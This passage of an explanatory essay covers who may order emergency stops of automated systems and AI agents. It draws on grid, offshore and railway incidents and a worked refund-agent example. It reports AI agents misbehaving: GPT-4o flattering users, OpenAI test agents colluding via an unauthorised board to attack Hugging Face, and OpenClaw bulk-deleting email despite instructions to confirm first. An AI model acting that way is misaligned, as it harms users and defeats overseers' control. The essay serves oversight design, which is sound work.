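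Stopping can be safe for one automated car but unsafe for a fleet. Each robotaxi that waited for an answer was in effect halted. Traffic can usually get around one car stopped in a junction, but dozens can block it. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them might mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

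Waymo eventually paused its service in the area after officials urged residents to stay off the roads. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. This resembles a category 1 stop in which the safe state is parked at the kerb rather than stopped wherever each car was. Waymo also began giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue next time, but people will check fewer of the crossings.

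### Why changes are riskier than halts

An operator who halts a system with a tested safe state knows roughly what will happen, but one who changes the system's behaviour and leaves it running is relying on a prediction about something nobody has tried. OpenAI had trouble making such a prediction even after weeks of testing.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said afterwards that its automated evaluations and small-scale trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

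OpenAI watched the model's behaviour over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid destabilising the service. Using the prompt edit to limit the harm during the rollback was sensible. The edit took effect quickly, but it was a new change to a model that had just behaved unexpectedly, whereas the rollback restored a version whose behaviour OpenAI already knew from wide use.

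A rollback is safe only if it reverses all the changes that were made together. Knight Capital's staff tried to fix their system by removing the new code from seven servers, but orders kept arriving with the setting that triggered Power Peg in the old code. The old code had been harmless before the update because orders did not yet carry that setting.

The low incident rate that the FCA reported for emergency changes is some evidence to the contrary, but many of those changes presumably went through a quick approval that an operator acting alone at night would not have.

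The operator should choose from changes the organisation has prepared in advance rather than write new ones during an emergency. A retailer whose agent issues refunds, for example, might prepare a refund cap of $100 a minute, a switch that sends large refunds to staff, and a rollback to last month's version of the agent and its settings. For each change, engineers would test the effect on real past traffic, write down how to undo it, and set a time when it expires or someone reviews it. If none of the prepared changes fits the fault, the operator halts the agent.

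In Zhu's similar design, a supervising agent may halt any task but may not approve the replacement it prefers, because the power to stop work does not include the power to decide what happens instead. This rule is harder to apply where stopping the system is unsafe, as with a hospital ventilator. In such cases, the organisation has to prepare more changes and a manual fallback.

### Matching actions to authority

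Zhu sorts decisions by how easily people can reverse them and how much they affect. Standard decisions are routine, narrow and reversible, and pre-approved policy covers them. Normal decisions are material but reversible, and need one reviewer. Major decisions affect a great deal or are hard to reverse, and need a second reviewer or a human. Emergency decisions contain an incident or recover from it. They use break-glass access (sealed credentials for use without prior approval) within preset bounds.

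Stops have their own scale in Zhu's design, with a different holder for each level:

- A **task stop** ends one piece of work.
- A **group stop** ends the work of a team of agents that share a task.
- An **organisation stop** prevents the system from issuing any new permissions and revokes every active one, and a human can always trigger it with one action.

The organisation stop comes close to ISO 13850's single human action. It works only if every consequential action passes through the software that checks permissions, and Zhu acknowledges that a shared credential or a tool that bypasses that software would defeat it. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, so the scheme is a reasonable starting point, but there isn't much evidence yet of how it performs.

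The group stop, the middle level, is easy to neglect. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately in a security test communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Halting one agent would have made little difference. A group stop should therefore cover all the agents that can reach one another, even if they were assigned to work separately. If the operator can't tell which agents belong to the group, she needs the organisation stop.

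The approval test from the previous section can be used to calculate the longest justified wait for approval at each of these levels. A broader or less reversible action raises *F*, the cost of ordering it needlessly, which justifies a longer wait. Under the earlier assumptions about the refund agent, a needless suspension cost $15,000, which justified waiting about four and a half minutes. A needless cap on refunds might cost only $1,000 in delays, and a justified one prevents $300 of loss a minute, so approval would have to arrive within 23 seconds. Needlessly shutting down all the retailer's agents might cost $150,000, which would justify waiting almost 44 minutes, but the time budget leaves only 13.

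She can suspend the refund agent at once rather than let the overpayments continue for those 13 minutes. If that stops them, the decision on a wider shutdown is no longer urgent. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) also favours containment over a kill switch. But starting with a narrow stop is wrong when the fault is spreading faster than the operator can follow it, because each narrow stop then takes time and misses part of the problem.

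A workable procedure is to record what each action on the list stops, what it leaves running, what harm it would do if the alarm were false, and how long it takes to undo. The operator may order narrow, reversible actions without approval, and may do the same for broader halts when approval could not come in time. Irreversible actions, such as deleting an agent's data, should stay off her list because they are rarely necessary to stop the harm and may destroy evidence of what caused it.

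These entries need checking, since an action that looks narrow may not be. The NCSC has also outlined a way to rate the risk of defensive security actions before automating them. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, says more research is needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions are low risk. One of his examples is analysing traffic logs to prove that an organisation knows every route clients use to connect to it. Until the retailer can do that for its payment system, it should treat cutting off that system as a broad action, even if the switch disconnects only one server.

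## Choosing who may order a stop

Each action on the retailer's list needs a person who may order it, or a rule that applies when nobody is available. Organisations use five main arrangements, and most need several at once because a rule that suits holding one refund would be reckless to use for shutting down every agent.

| Who or what stops the system | Best case | Time budget it suits | Main weakness |
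|---|---|---|---|
| Any worker | People nearby can see the danger | A minute or more, if the switch is at hand | Misuse, or a stop by someone who doesn't know its side effects |
| A named operator on shift | The danger shows only on instruments | Ten minutes or more | The operator may be absent or misinformed |
| Two people together | An insider might abuse a drastic action | Diagnosis time plus a slow wait for the second person | Either person can block a justified stop |
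| Default-to-stop rule | An alarm may go unanswered | Long enough to check the alarm | People get used to clearing alarms |
| Automatic trigger | The fault is faster than people | Seconds to a few minutes | It reacts only to what its designers foresaw |

The ten-minute minimum for a named operator allows time to work out what an alarm means. A worker who can see the harm directly doesn't need that time.

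### Any worker

The first person to notice a danger is often a junior worker or a contractor. Stop-work authority lets that person halt the work without first finding a manager. US offshore oil and gas rules contain a fairly complete version of this authority, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster shows why its parts are needed.

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon lost control of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Gas spread over the rig and exploded, killing eleven people. One of the crew's last resorts was an emergency disconnect, which would have released the rig from the equipment on the seabed.

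On the Deepwater Horizon, it was unclear who could order a stop. According to the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), a licensed master commanded the rig at sea, while an offshore installation manager directed the crew whenever the rig was attached to a well. But the policy of Transocean, the rig's owner, put the master in command during an emergency, according to an analysis by Boebert and Blossom quoted in World Oil (2016). On the night of the blowout, the rig was both attached to a well and in an emergency, so both men had a claim to command. In hearing testimony reprinted by AwesomeStories, the installation manager said a stop could be ordered by the driller, the toolpusher (the drilling crew's supervisor), himself and, "I guess", the captain in a real emergency.

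On the bridge, senior officers argued over whether anyone had given the order and who was entitled to give it. The captain asked Daun Winslow, a Transocean division manager who was on board but outside the chain of command, whether he should disconnect. Winslow testified that he replied, "If you haven't disconnected by now, please do," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010). The Wall Street Journal's *On doomed rig there was nobody in charge* reports that an officer who had radioed a mayday on her own initiative said the captain told her, "I didn't give you authority to do that."

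The argument between the master and the installation manager didn't cause the disconnect to fail. The subsea supervisor had tried it before they finished talking, and although his panel indicated that it had worked, the rig was still attached. Both explosions had also happened by then, so clearer authority at that point would probably not have saved the rig. It could have mattered a great deal if the equipment had still been working, because everyone on the bridge had to agree that this was an emergency before they could know who was in charge.

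Three years later, US regulators added rules that settle most of these questions. The current text is in *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR). Everyone working at an offshore facility, including contractors, has the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, so the worker who calls the stop doesn't need to know how to carry it out.

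The rules also require one person on each facility to hold "ultimate work authority", the final say over what happens there. If several facilities are joined or working close together, one person must hold it over the whole operation. Everyone must know who that person is at all times, including when the authority passes to someone else. In an emergency, this person may take whatever action they judge most effective, and only they can decide that the danger is over and work may resume. They must record that decision in writing as soon as practicable.

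Under these rules, the subsea supervisor needs no permission to call a stop, and the captain has no reason to consult a visiting manager. Hundreds of people can stop the work, but only one can restart it. That imbalance makes sense if an unnecessary pause does much less harm than a blowout.

The offshore threshold would not help the retailer, though. It covers conditions that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, and paying a customer twice causes none of these. The retailer has to base its own threshold on something its staff can recognise, such as two payments against the same order number.

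The company also has to decide what any worker may stop. Suppose all 200 of its employees can suspend the refund agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so needlessly. The company should then expect two needless stops a year, which at $15,000 each cost $30,000. An employee who catches a fault 50 minutes before the operator would have saves $20,000, so the rule pays for itself if employees make at least three such catches every two years. With 20,000 employees, the same rule would produce 200 needless stops a year and cost $3 million. A large company should therefore let everyone stop a single refund but give fewer people the power to suspend the agent.

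Some needless stops will be deliberate. Perez cites the British train company Greater Anglia, which recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. These caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. He also notes that when anyone can press a button, it is hard to find out afterwards who did. Software can make this easier by requiring a login, which records who ordered the stop without making them get permission first.

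Where an abrupt stop is dangerous, a worker may be allowed only to request one. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend shutting down a unit, and to let the qualified operator in charge of that unit order the shutdown. Passenger alarms on modern British trains apply the brakes at a platform, but between stations they alert the driver, who chooses whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform.

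The operator should also acknowledge a request at once, even if she needs ten minutes to decide. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers. An employee who reports a faulty AI agent and hears nothing may likewise try something riskier, such as changing a shared password.

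### A named operator on shift

Many faults are invisible to anyone without the right instruments and training. A shortage of capacity on a power grid, for example, appears as readings in a control room. In such cases it makes sense to let the operator who watches the readings order a stop, but she can act only on what they show.

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the Ohio control room of the power company FirstEnergy. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off, pushing their load onto other lines. The operators began to understand the situation at about 15:45. At 16:05:57, the overloaded Sammis-Star line shut off, and a blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario.

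The joint US-Canadian task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed. Its modelling suggested that a smaller cut of 500 to 1,000 megawatts, made before 15:41, would have kept that line in service. A stop may therefore need to be broader the longer it is delayed.

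Industry policy gave FirstEnergy's operators both the authority and the responsibility to make the cut without asking permission. For most of the afternoon they didn't know there was an emergency, because their alarms were silent and they rarely shared the warnings that neighbouring companies and power plants phoned in. When they realised, they had about 20 minutes left and could switch off only a few circuits remotely. After the blackout, the North American grid standards body NERC ordered FirstEnergy to develop the ability to cut 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes.

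Outsiders could see the problem better but had less power to act on it. Two neighbouring grid organisations noticed an overload at about 15:35 and started arranging a standard relief procedure, which usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to have any effect. The amount requested was so unusual that staff paused to confirm the reason for it. The overloaded line shut off for good at 15:41. The procedure would hardly have helped, because only a cut by FirstEnergy could have relieved the line. An operator's authority therefore has to cover the part of the system where a stop would work.

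The task force also thought that operators might hesitate to cut off customers if doing so could get them sued or punished. It recommended that legislators protect companies and individuals from lawsuits when they cut demand under approved guidelines, and that regulators say publicly that such cuts are not a sign of operator failure. Fear of blame is only one reason people hold back, but this protection is easy to promise in advance.

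The grid's rules now require action as well as permitting it. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires a company that operates transmission lines to act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Power plants and local distributors must follow the company's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements, and they must tell the company if they can't comply. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* places a similar duty on the regional coordinators that oversee these companies. In 2003, FirstEnergy's coordinator lacked clear authority to take the necessary action.

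A duty to stop also gives regulators something to enforce, because failing to use a purely optional power is not a violation. *NERC Case Notes*, by the law firm White & Case, describes a finding against American Electric Power over an overloaded line in Michigan in June 2010. Investigators determined that the company had not cut customer demand as the rules required, and classed the violation as severe.

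But these duties fall on companies, and the staff in a company's control room may not feel free to carry them out. A rule from Alberta's grid operator, AESO's *Operating Personnel Responsibility and Authority* (2016), is more direct and requires the organisation to give its control-room staff authority to "independently direct real time actions". NERC once had a standard with the same title, but its draft *RTOSDT Implementation Plan* (2010) lists that standard as retired. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* still makes the certified operator at each post ultimately responsible for the reliability work there, even when an uncertified colleague carries it out.

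The retailer should copy Alberta's wording into the night operator's job description. "The company will stop faulty agents promptly" is a commitment to customers, and it leaves the operator unsure whether she may stop one herself.

### When the authority is somewhere else

Naming a person who may order a stop is of limited use if that person is far from the danger. On 6 July 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry examined why two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping after the fire began, while their managers sought permission from shore to stop. Their oil kept up the pressure in the pipeline system they shared with Piper and helped to feed the fire.

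Shutting down a platform is expensive, which was some reason to involve people on shore. But they knew less about the fire than the managers offshore did, and pumping continued during the discussions. The US requirement that one person have final authority over linked facilities addresses part of this problem. Companies should also let the manager of each linked site stop its output when a connected site is in trouble, without asking the person in charge of all of them.

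The same rule should apply to linked software. Suppose another of the retailer's agents reads customer emails and passes refund requests to the refund agent. Whoever runs the email agent should be able to stop it from passing on those requests when they hear that refunds have gone wrong, even if the email agent itself is working correctly.

Compliance staff may spot a problem in a system they don't run. The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, RTS 6 (Delegated Regulation 2017/589), address this by requiring that compliance staff always have either access to the firm's "kill functionality" or direct contact with the people who can use it. Every firm must have this function, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, was responsible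 for each order.

If compliance staff have to phone someone who can stop the system, the call delays the stop. At Knight Capital's average loss of $10.2 million a minute, a two-minute call would have cost over $20 million. Giving compliance staff direct access is faster, but RTS 6 requires them to have only a general understanding of how the algorithms work. They might, for instance, cancel every order without realising that the firm needs one of them to offset the risk of shares it has already bought.

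The kill function cancels waiting orders but can't reverse completed trades. Orders from Knight's router became trades almost at once, so cancelling the rest would have done little unless someone also stopped the router from sending more. Anyone with authority over a "kill switch" should know whether it cancels waiting orders, blocks new ones, or reverses completed trades.

### Two people together

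Requiring two people to order a stop protects against a saboteur, an impostor or one person's bad judgment. It works well when both are in the same room, as in a control centre with two operators on every shift, but it is slow and unreliable when someone has to find the second person.

The reliability of a two-person rule depends on how the organisation chooses the pair. If each off-duty person has a 90% chance of being reached within five minutes, as assumed earlier, a rule that requires two particular people succeeds 81% of the time, and one that accepts any two of three succeeds 97% of the time. Under the earlier model of response times, accepting any two of three also cuts the average wait from 3.3 minutes to 1.8. Both rules would do worse on a public holiday.

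A two-person rule guards against malicious stops, but it also lets either person block or delay a legitimate one. If a member of staff is collecting the retailer's double refunds himself, he can keep them coming by refusing to approve the stop or by not answering his phone.

A second approval doesn't help if the system never checks who is giving it. The AI agent that shut itself down for a stranger using someone else's display name might also have accepted a second approval from the same stranger under another name. Each person needs a login that the system verifies outside the chat where the request arrives.

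For most stops, it is better to let one person with a verified login act alone. Two-person control suits actions that are hard to undo, such as permanently deleting records, and actions that would make the system harder to stop, such as switching off an automatic trigger. Restarting a halted system may also warrant a second person's approval, since there is usually time to get it.

### A default-to-stop rule

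All the arrangements so far depend on somebody acting. A default-to-stop rule instead halts the system after an alarm unless someone shows in time that the alarm is false.

Victorian railways had an early system for ordering emergency stops. If a train broke down on the line, a guard walked back along the track and clipped small explosive charges called detonators to the rail, where the wheels of the next train would set them off. In an 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway that Perez consulted, a driver who heard a detonator had to stop, then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. The guard might have been injured or out of sight, or his lamp might have gone out, and the driver could not tell any of these from an all-clear.

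The railway also gave many people the right and the means to raise the alarm. Engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen all had to carry detonators on duty, and anyone who received a warning had little discretion to ignore it. These rules suited railways because a train is usually safer stopped than moving, as long as the drivers of any trains behind it know it has stopped.

The retailer can use a timer in the same way. When the alert on total refunds fires, 20 minutes into the fault, a 20-minute countdown begins. If nobody has cleared the alert by the end, software suspends the agent. Suspending it and confirming that payments have stopped takes 5 more minutes, for a total of 45, which is within the 50-minute time budget. An operator takes 12 minutes on average to investigate, so the countdown also leaves enough time for a slow investigation.

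Whether this is worthwhile depends on what would happen without it. In the terms of the approval test, with *p* now the chance that an uninvestigated alert is real and *t* the number of minutes the fault would run on if nothing intervened, halting on silence pays on average if

*pLt* > (1 − *p*)*F*

With the earlier figures, *p* is 0.3, a needless stop (*F*) costs $15,000 and the loss (*L*) is $400 a minute. The rule then saves money on average if the fault would otherwise run for more than about 88 minutes. Suppose the fault starts at two in the morning and the next shift arrives at eight. The timer would suspend the agent at 2:40, preventing 320 minutes of overpayments. That saves $128,000 if the alert is real. Since the chance of that is 30%, the average saving is $38,400, compared with an average cost of $10,500 from needless halts. On a weekday afternoon, when a colleague would certainly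 look within the hour, a reminder to the operator is better than an automatic halt by the same calculation. The retailer's $20,000 loss limit still applies, however, so the reminder has to reach someone who can act within the time budget.

The weak point of a default-to-stop rule is the person who clears the alarm. In 2014, a release of toxic gas at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas killed four workers. High-pressure alarms had sounded, but the control-room staff attributed them to a common, long-standing problem with liquid in the pipes. A default-to-stop rule might not have helped, because the staff had an explanation and could have cleared the alarm in good faith. The rule should therefore require evidence about the particular alarm, and "It does this every month" shouldn't be enough. For the refund agent, that might mean checking ten recent payments against their order numbers to see whether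 customers are being paid twice.

An attacker can also exploit the default by triggering a false alarm and then keeping the operator too busy to respond. And a system with no safe state must not stop just because nobody responds. But where halting is safe and causes little disruption, a default stop is a good solution when the approver can't be reached. OpenAI's default pause applies the same idea to AI.

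### An automatic trigger

An automatic trigger takes effect without anyone having to respond. Railways eventually replaced most detonators with radio and with a short wire that a crew clips across both rails. The wire makes the signalling system register the track as occupied, so the signals behind the train turn to danger without anyone else deciding.

Choosing which stops to automate is difficult. Deepwater Horizon had 27 combustible-gas detectors. Thirteen triggered automatic responses, such as shutting off fans and electrical power in the affected area. The other fourteen, including those for the engine-room ventilation, only sounded and displayed an alarm. The engines kept the floating rig in position, so an automatic shutdown could have let it drift and forced an emergency disconnect. Designers therefore had a reason to make a crew member confirm the alarm before the engines shut down.

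On the night of the blowout, the crew had very little time to decide what to do. They didn't shut down the main engines or stop outside air from entering the machinery spaces. The National Academies found that the rig had no automatic way to react to signs of a massive blowout, so the response was left entirely to the crew. The committee also described ignition as almost inevitable once so much gas had reached the rig, and no investigation has identified the exact source, so it is uncertain whether an automatic engine shutdown would have prevented the explosions.

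Designers could have distinguished between a small gas reading, which a person has time to check, and several detectors sounding at once, which leaves no time. A company can make the same distinction for its AI agents. The retailer might page the operator when refunds reach twice their normal rate and suspend the agent automatically when they reach ten times the normal rate. Whoever sets these thresholds should also be listed in the authority table, because they are deciding in advance when the system will stop.

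Automatic triggers are also software, so someone can tamper with them. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant after it accidentally shut the plant down. Its creators had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. An AI agent that can edit its own spending cut-off presents a similar risk, so the trigger should run on a system the agent can't change. A person should also keep the power to stop the agent in case the trigger misses something.

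### A sample authority table

The table below combines these arrangements for the retailer. "Operator" includes her deputy when he has taken over. The head of operations has final authority, or a named stand-in does when the head is off duty.

| Action | Who may order it alone | Whom to tell at once | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one refund | Any employee or contractor | Operator | When the operator pays or rejects the refund |
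| Cap refunds at $100 a minute | Operator | Refunds manager | After four hours, when the agent is suspended unless the refunds manager renews the cap |
| Suspend the refund agent | Operator, or the timer if nobody clears an alert within 20 minutes | Refunds manager, customer service | It doesn't lapse |
| Return to last month's version | Operator | On-call engineer | At noon the next working day, when the agent is suspended unless the engineer renews the change |
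| Stop every agent that can reach the refund agent | Operator | The manager of each affected agent | It doesn't lapse |
| Shut down every agent | Any one of three duty managers, or the operator if none answers within 13 minutes or the fault is outrunning narrower stops | Head of operations, all departments | It doesn't lapse |
| Delete an agent's data or logs | Nobody during an emergency | Not applicable | Not applicable |

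In the last column, silence is treated as it is on the railway. When a change expires, the system is suspended until someone with restart authority ends the suspension. If a refund cap simply expired overnight, the faulty agent would return to full speed while staff were asleep. Staff still have a reason to review the suspension promptly, because customers are waiting for their refunds.

The people in the third column are told about the action, but they don't need to agree to it. A notification can easily turn into an approval if the operator waits for a reply out of politeness. The procedure should be to act first and send the message afterwards, unless the message takes only a few seconds.

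#### Deputies

A deputy needs the operator's full powers, or the most serious decisions will still wait for her. It must also be clear when he takes over. For the retailer, that could be when the operator hands over her shift or when she hasn't acknowledged an alert within five minutes. If the alert fires at 2:20, the deputy is in charge from 2:25 and has 15 minutes before the timer suspends the agent, which is enough for an average investigation.

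This handover depends on a clock, so nobody has to agree about how serious the situation is. The handover on Deepwater Horizon depended on whether the rig was in an emergency, which people could dispute. At an ordinary change of shift, the outgoing operator should keep the authority until the incoming one confirms that she has it. Otherwise, each may believe for a few minutes that the other is in charge.

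If the operator wakes up at 2:30 and finds that her deputy has taken over, the deputy should remain in charge until he hands the authority back. She can still order a stop, but two people giving separate instructions for repairing the agent could make matters worse.

#### When two people disagree

If the operator wants to suspend the refund agent and the refunds manager wants to keep it running, the agent should stop. The head of operations can then hear both arguments and decide whether to end the suspension. This follows the offshore rules, under which others must obey a stop until the person with final authority ends it. It also resembles a NERC rule for the power grid that requires a company to use the most restrictive limit when the system's operating limits differ.

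One drawback is that the most nervous person in the company ends up making the decisions, so the table gives broad powers to few people. An overly cautious person who holds a single refund delays only one customer. If an operator repeatedly stops the agent for poor reasons, the company can retrain her or adjust the alert, but it shouldn't let a colleague overrule her while the agent is still paying people.

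Someone receiving a stop order may also believe that carrying it out would be dangerous. The grid's exceptions are a good model for this case. An engineer may decline an instruction only if it is impossible or would itself cause harm. He must say so immediately and should then propose another way to reach a safe state. For example, if he knows that suspending the refund agent will let its list of stolen cards expire, he can copy the list to another system and then suspend the agent. He may not decline because he thinks the stop is unnecessary, since the operator has already made that judgment.

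Disagreements about scope need a slightly different rule, because a broader stop isn't always more cautious. If the operator wants to suspend one agent and a duty manager wants to shut down all of them, they should suspend that one immediately and ask the head of operations to decide about the others by a deadline. If no decision comes by then, the broader shutdown goes ahead, provided that the company has tested it and knows that the agents' other work can safely stop. If the company hasn't tested it, the operator should cut off the remaining agents' access to payments but leave them running until someone who understands them is on the phone.

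## Giving operators working access and testing it

The authority table lets the retailer's night operator suspend the refund agent without anyone else's approval. Suppose she tries to do so at 2:32 and finds that her account lacks the administrator role. The IT night desk can grant it, but only if someone there answers the phone. The agent will keep paying customers twice until the desk acts, even though no policy document lists the desk as an approver.

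If an operator needs something another person controls to stop a system, the stop has an unwritten approval step. Her security key may be in a locked drawer in another building, or the payment provider may cancel the agent's credential only through a support queue. A login that depends on the failed system is worse, because even a willing colleague can't let her in.

### When the failure locks out the people who could fix it

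On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to check capacity on the network linking Facebook's data centres disconnected all the centres. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook (2021) reported that its engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate one kept for emergencies. The failure also made the company's DNS servers (the internet's address book) unreachable, which broke many of the internal tools the engineers would have used to investigate.

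Facebook had to send engineers to the buildings. Getting them to work on the equipment took extra time because the buildings were hard to enter and the equipment was hard to modify, even on site. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and lasted until the evening, according to Communications of the ACM. Although these engineers were restoring a service, operators trying to halt one would depend on the same networks and logins.

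Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar problem on 18 November 2025, when a faulty file crashed software across its network. Customers log in to its control panel through Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool for telling people from bots. Prince (2025) reports in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that Turnstile was down too, so most users couldn't log in. The service that checks who may open a company's internal applications also turned most people away until 13:05, more than an hour and a half after the first errors, though anyone already logged in to that service was unaffected. After the main fault was fixed, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel and kept some customers out for another 50 minutes.

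*Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's repair plan, says that security systems also kept the company's own staff from the tools they needed during the November outage and another on 5 December.

Cloudflare had run into this kind of dependency before. In July 2019, a bad firewall rule took down services that staff needed to fix the problem (BYU, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). In June 2025, a storage failure disrupted Turnstile as well as the access-checking service and parts of the control panel (Hartman and Desai, 2025, *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*). An organisation's old incident reports are an easy place to start looking for access problems. These two outages also suggest that fixing one dependency doesn't keep others from appearing.

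### Tracing a stop from decision to effect

To find the rest, an auditor can sit beside the operator on an ordinary night as she stops a test copy of the agent, using the laptop and login she would use in a real stop. For each step, the auditor writes down what the operator needs, who controls it, which systems it relies on and how long it takes. The auditor traces the stop through to the payment provider's records, because checking the retailer's own control page would show only that the page had changed.

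The table gives an invented trace for the refund agent.

| Step | What she needs | What holds her up | Time | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | Company login | Nothing tonight, but the login service and the agent share a cloud provider | 2 min | A second login hosted elsewhere |
| Prove her identity | Security key | The key is at the office | 20 min | A second key where she works at night |
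| Open the agent's controls | Administrator role | The IT night desk has to grant it | 12 min | A permanent role that can only stop agents |
| Suspend payment access | One click | Nothing | 1 min | None |
| Confirm that payments have stopped | Payment provider's records | Only the finance team can see them | 10 min | Read-only access |

The alert and her investigation have already taken 32 minutes. The first four steps take another 35, so the agent overpays for 67 minutes and loses $26,800, which is over the retailer's $20,000 limit. After the repairs, the whole sequence fits into the 5 minutes budgeted for it.

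Each dependency can fail as well as cause delay. An operator who needs the key, the role and the records can't act if any one is missing, just as one refusal blocks an action that three approvers must all agree to.

For every step that needs someone else, the retailer can ask whether it would accept that person as a formal approver. The earlier test allowed about four and a half minutes for approval to suspend this agent, so the night desk's 12 minutes are too long. The security key, by contrast, protects against stolen passwords, and the retailer can keep that protection by moving the key closer.

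The auditor should then block the normal login service in a test environment and have the operator try again. Two routes that look independent on a diagram may both rely on the same network or address book, and people rarely notice until one of them fails.

AI agents need several traces because no single control can shut them down, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to halt an agent at each site where someone can do so. The retailer should therefore run one trace for its own servers, one for the payment provider and one for the company that supplies the model.

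Facebook decided that its tight security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That tradeoff is reasonable for access that lets someone reconfigure a global network, but less convincing for a role that can only stop things. A thief who steals the refund agent's full administrator password could send the refunds to himself, while a thief with a stop-only login could cause a needless stop costing $15,000. The retailer can reasonably make stop-only access much easier to reach.

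### Break-glass access

Even a well-placed login can fail, so the operator needs break-glass access as a second way in. The retailer could set it up like this:

1. Create an emergency account that doesn't use the company's normal login service. Limit it to the stops and prepared changes that the authority table lets the operator order.
2. Put its password and a security key in a sealed envelope in the control room, and a second set where the deputy works. Add printed instructions with numerical network addresses, since names stop working when DNS fails. An online password manager is no use to someone who can't log in to it.
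3. Let the operator and deputy on every shift open the envelope without asking anyone.
4. Alert the security team and the head of operations whenever someone uses the account. The account must work whether or not they respond, and its user must not be able to turn the alert off.
5. End the login session after four hours but leave the stop in force, since a suspension doesn't lapse under the authority table.
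6. Change the password and the key the next working day, reseal the envelope, and log in once with the new set to make sure it works. Then pass the record of what the operator did to whoever reviews emergency actions.

Cloudflare's experience suggests that organisations give too few people emergency access. In a 2026 report on its completed repairs, Cloudflare said that it had restricted its break-glass routes to a handful of people and that the routes reached only some of its tools. It audited the tools that staff need to see, debug and change its systems, then built backup authorisation for 18 key services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 people practised using the new routes. Cloudflare hasn't published how long they took, so it's hard to judge how much faster a real response would be.

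Wider access means more envelopes to lose and more people who might misuse one. The stop-only limit keeps the damage small, and the alert makes secret use difficult. If operators open the envelope every week, the ordinary login probably needs fixing.

### Sending the order around the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, could send messages to an AI agent from her phone but couldn't stop it. She had told the agent, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw, to confirm with her before acting on her email, but it began deleting emails in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop by instant message. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces her post of 23 February, in which she wrote that she "had to RUN" to the computer hosting the agent.

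Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it followed her instruction to check with her, but her real inbox was too large for it. OpenClaw compresses older parts of a conversation when they grow too long, and it may have lost the instruction that way.

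Her instruction to ask first was only text for the model to follow, and a stop order sent by chat can be treated the same way. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that a message sent while the agent is working steers the current task by default. The surrounding software aborts the task only if the whole message matches a phrase on a fixed list, such as "stop" or "please stop". "Please stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so the model would receive it as guidance.

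The developers lengthened the list in a version numbered for 24 February, the day after Yue's post. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) don't mention her, but the additions include "do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The longer list helps, but a frightened person shouldn't have to guess which words will stop the system.

A stop order should go to ordinary software that carries it out without consulting the model. Some products already handle certain commands this way. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a few exact words, each beginning with an exclamation mark, that run a fixed action, such as restarting a stuck session, without starting a normal exchange with the model. In OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, the gateway, the program that connects the chat to the model, handles commands itself. A single button on a phone page would be even better for an operator, as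 long as the page still works when the agent's computer doesn't respond.

OpenClaw's documentation also shows how easily stopping an agent can depend on the agent itself. To end a background process the agent has started, the user asks the agent to run the command that kills it. A trace should treat this as a step the user can't complete alone, because it relies on the system that has gone wrong.

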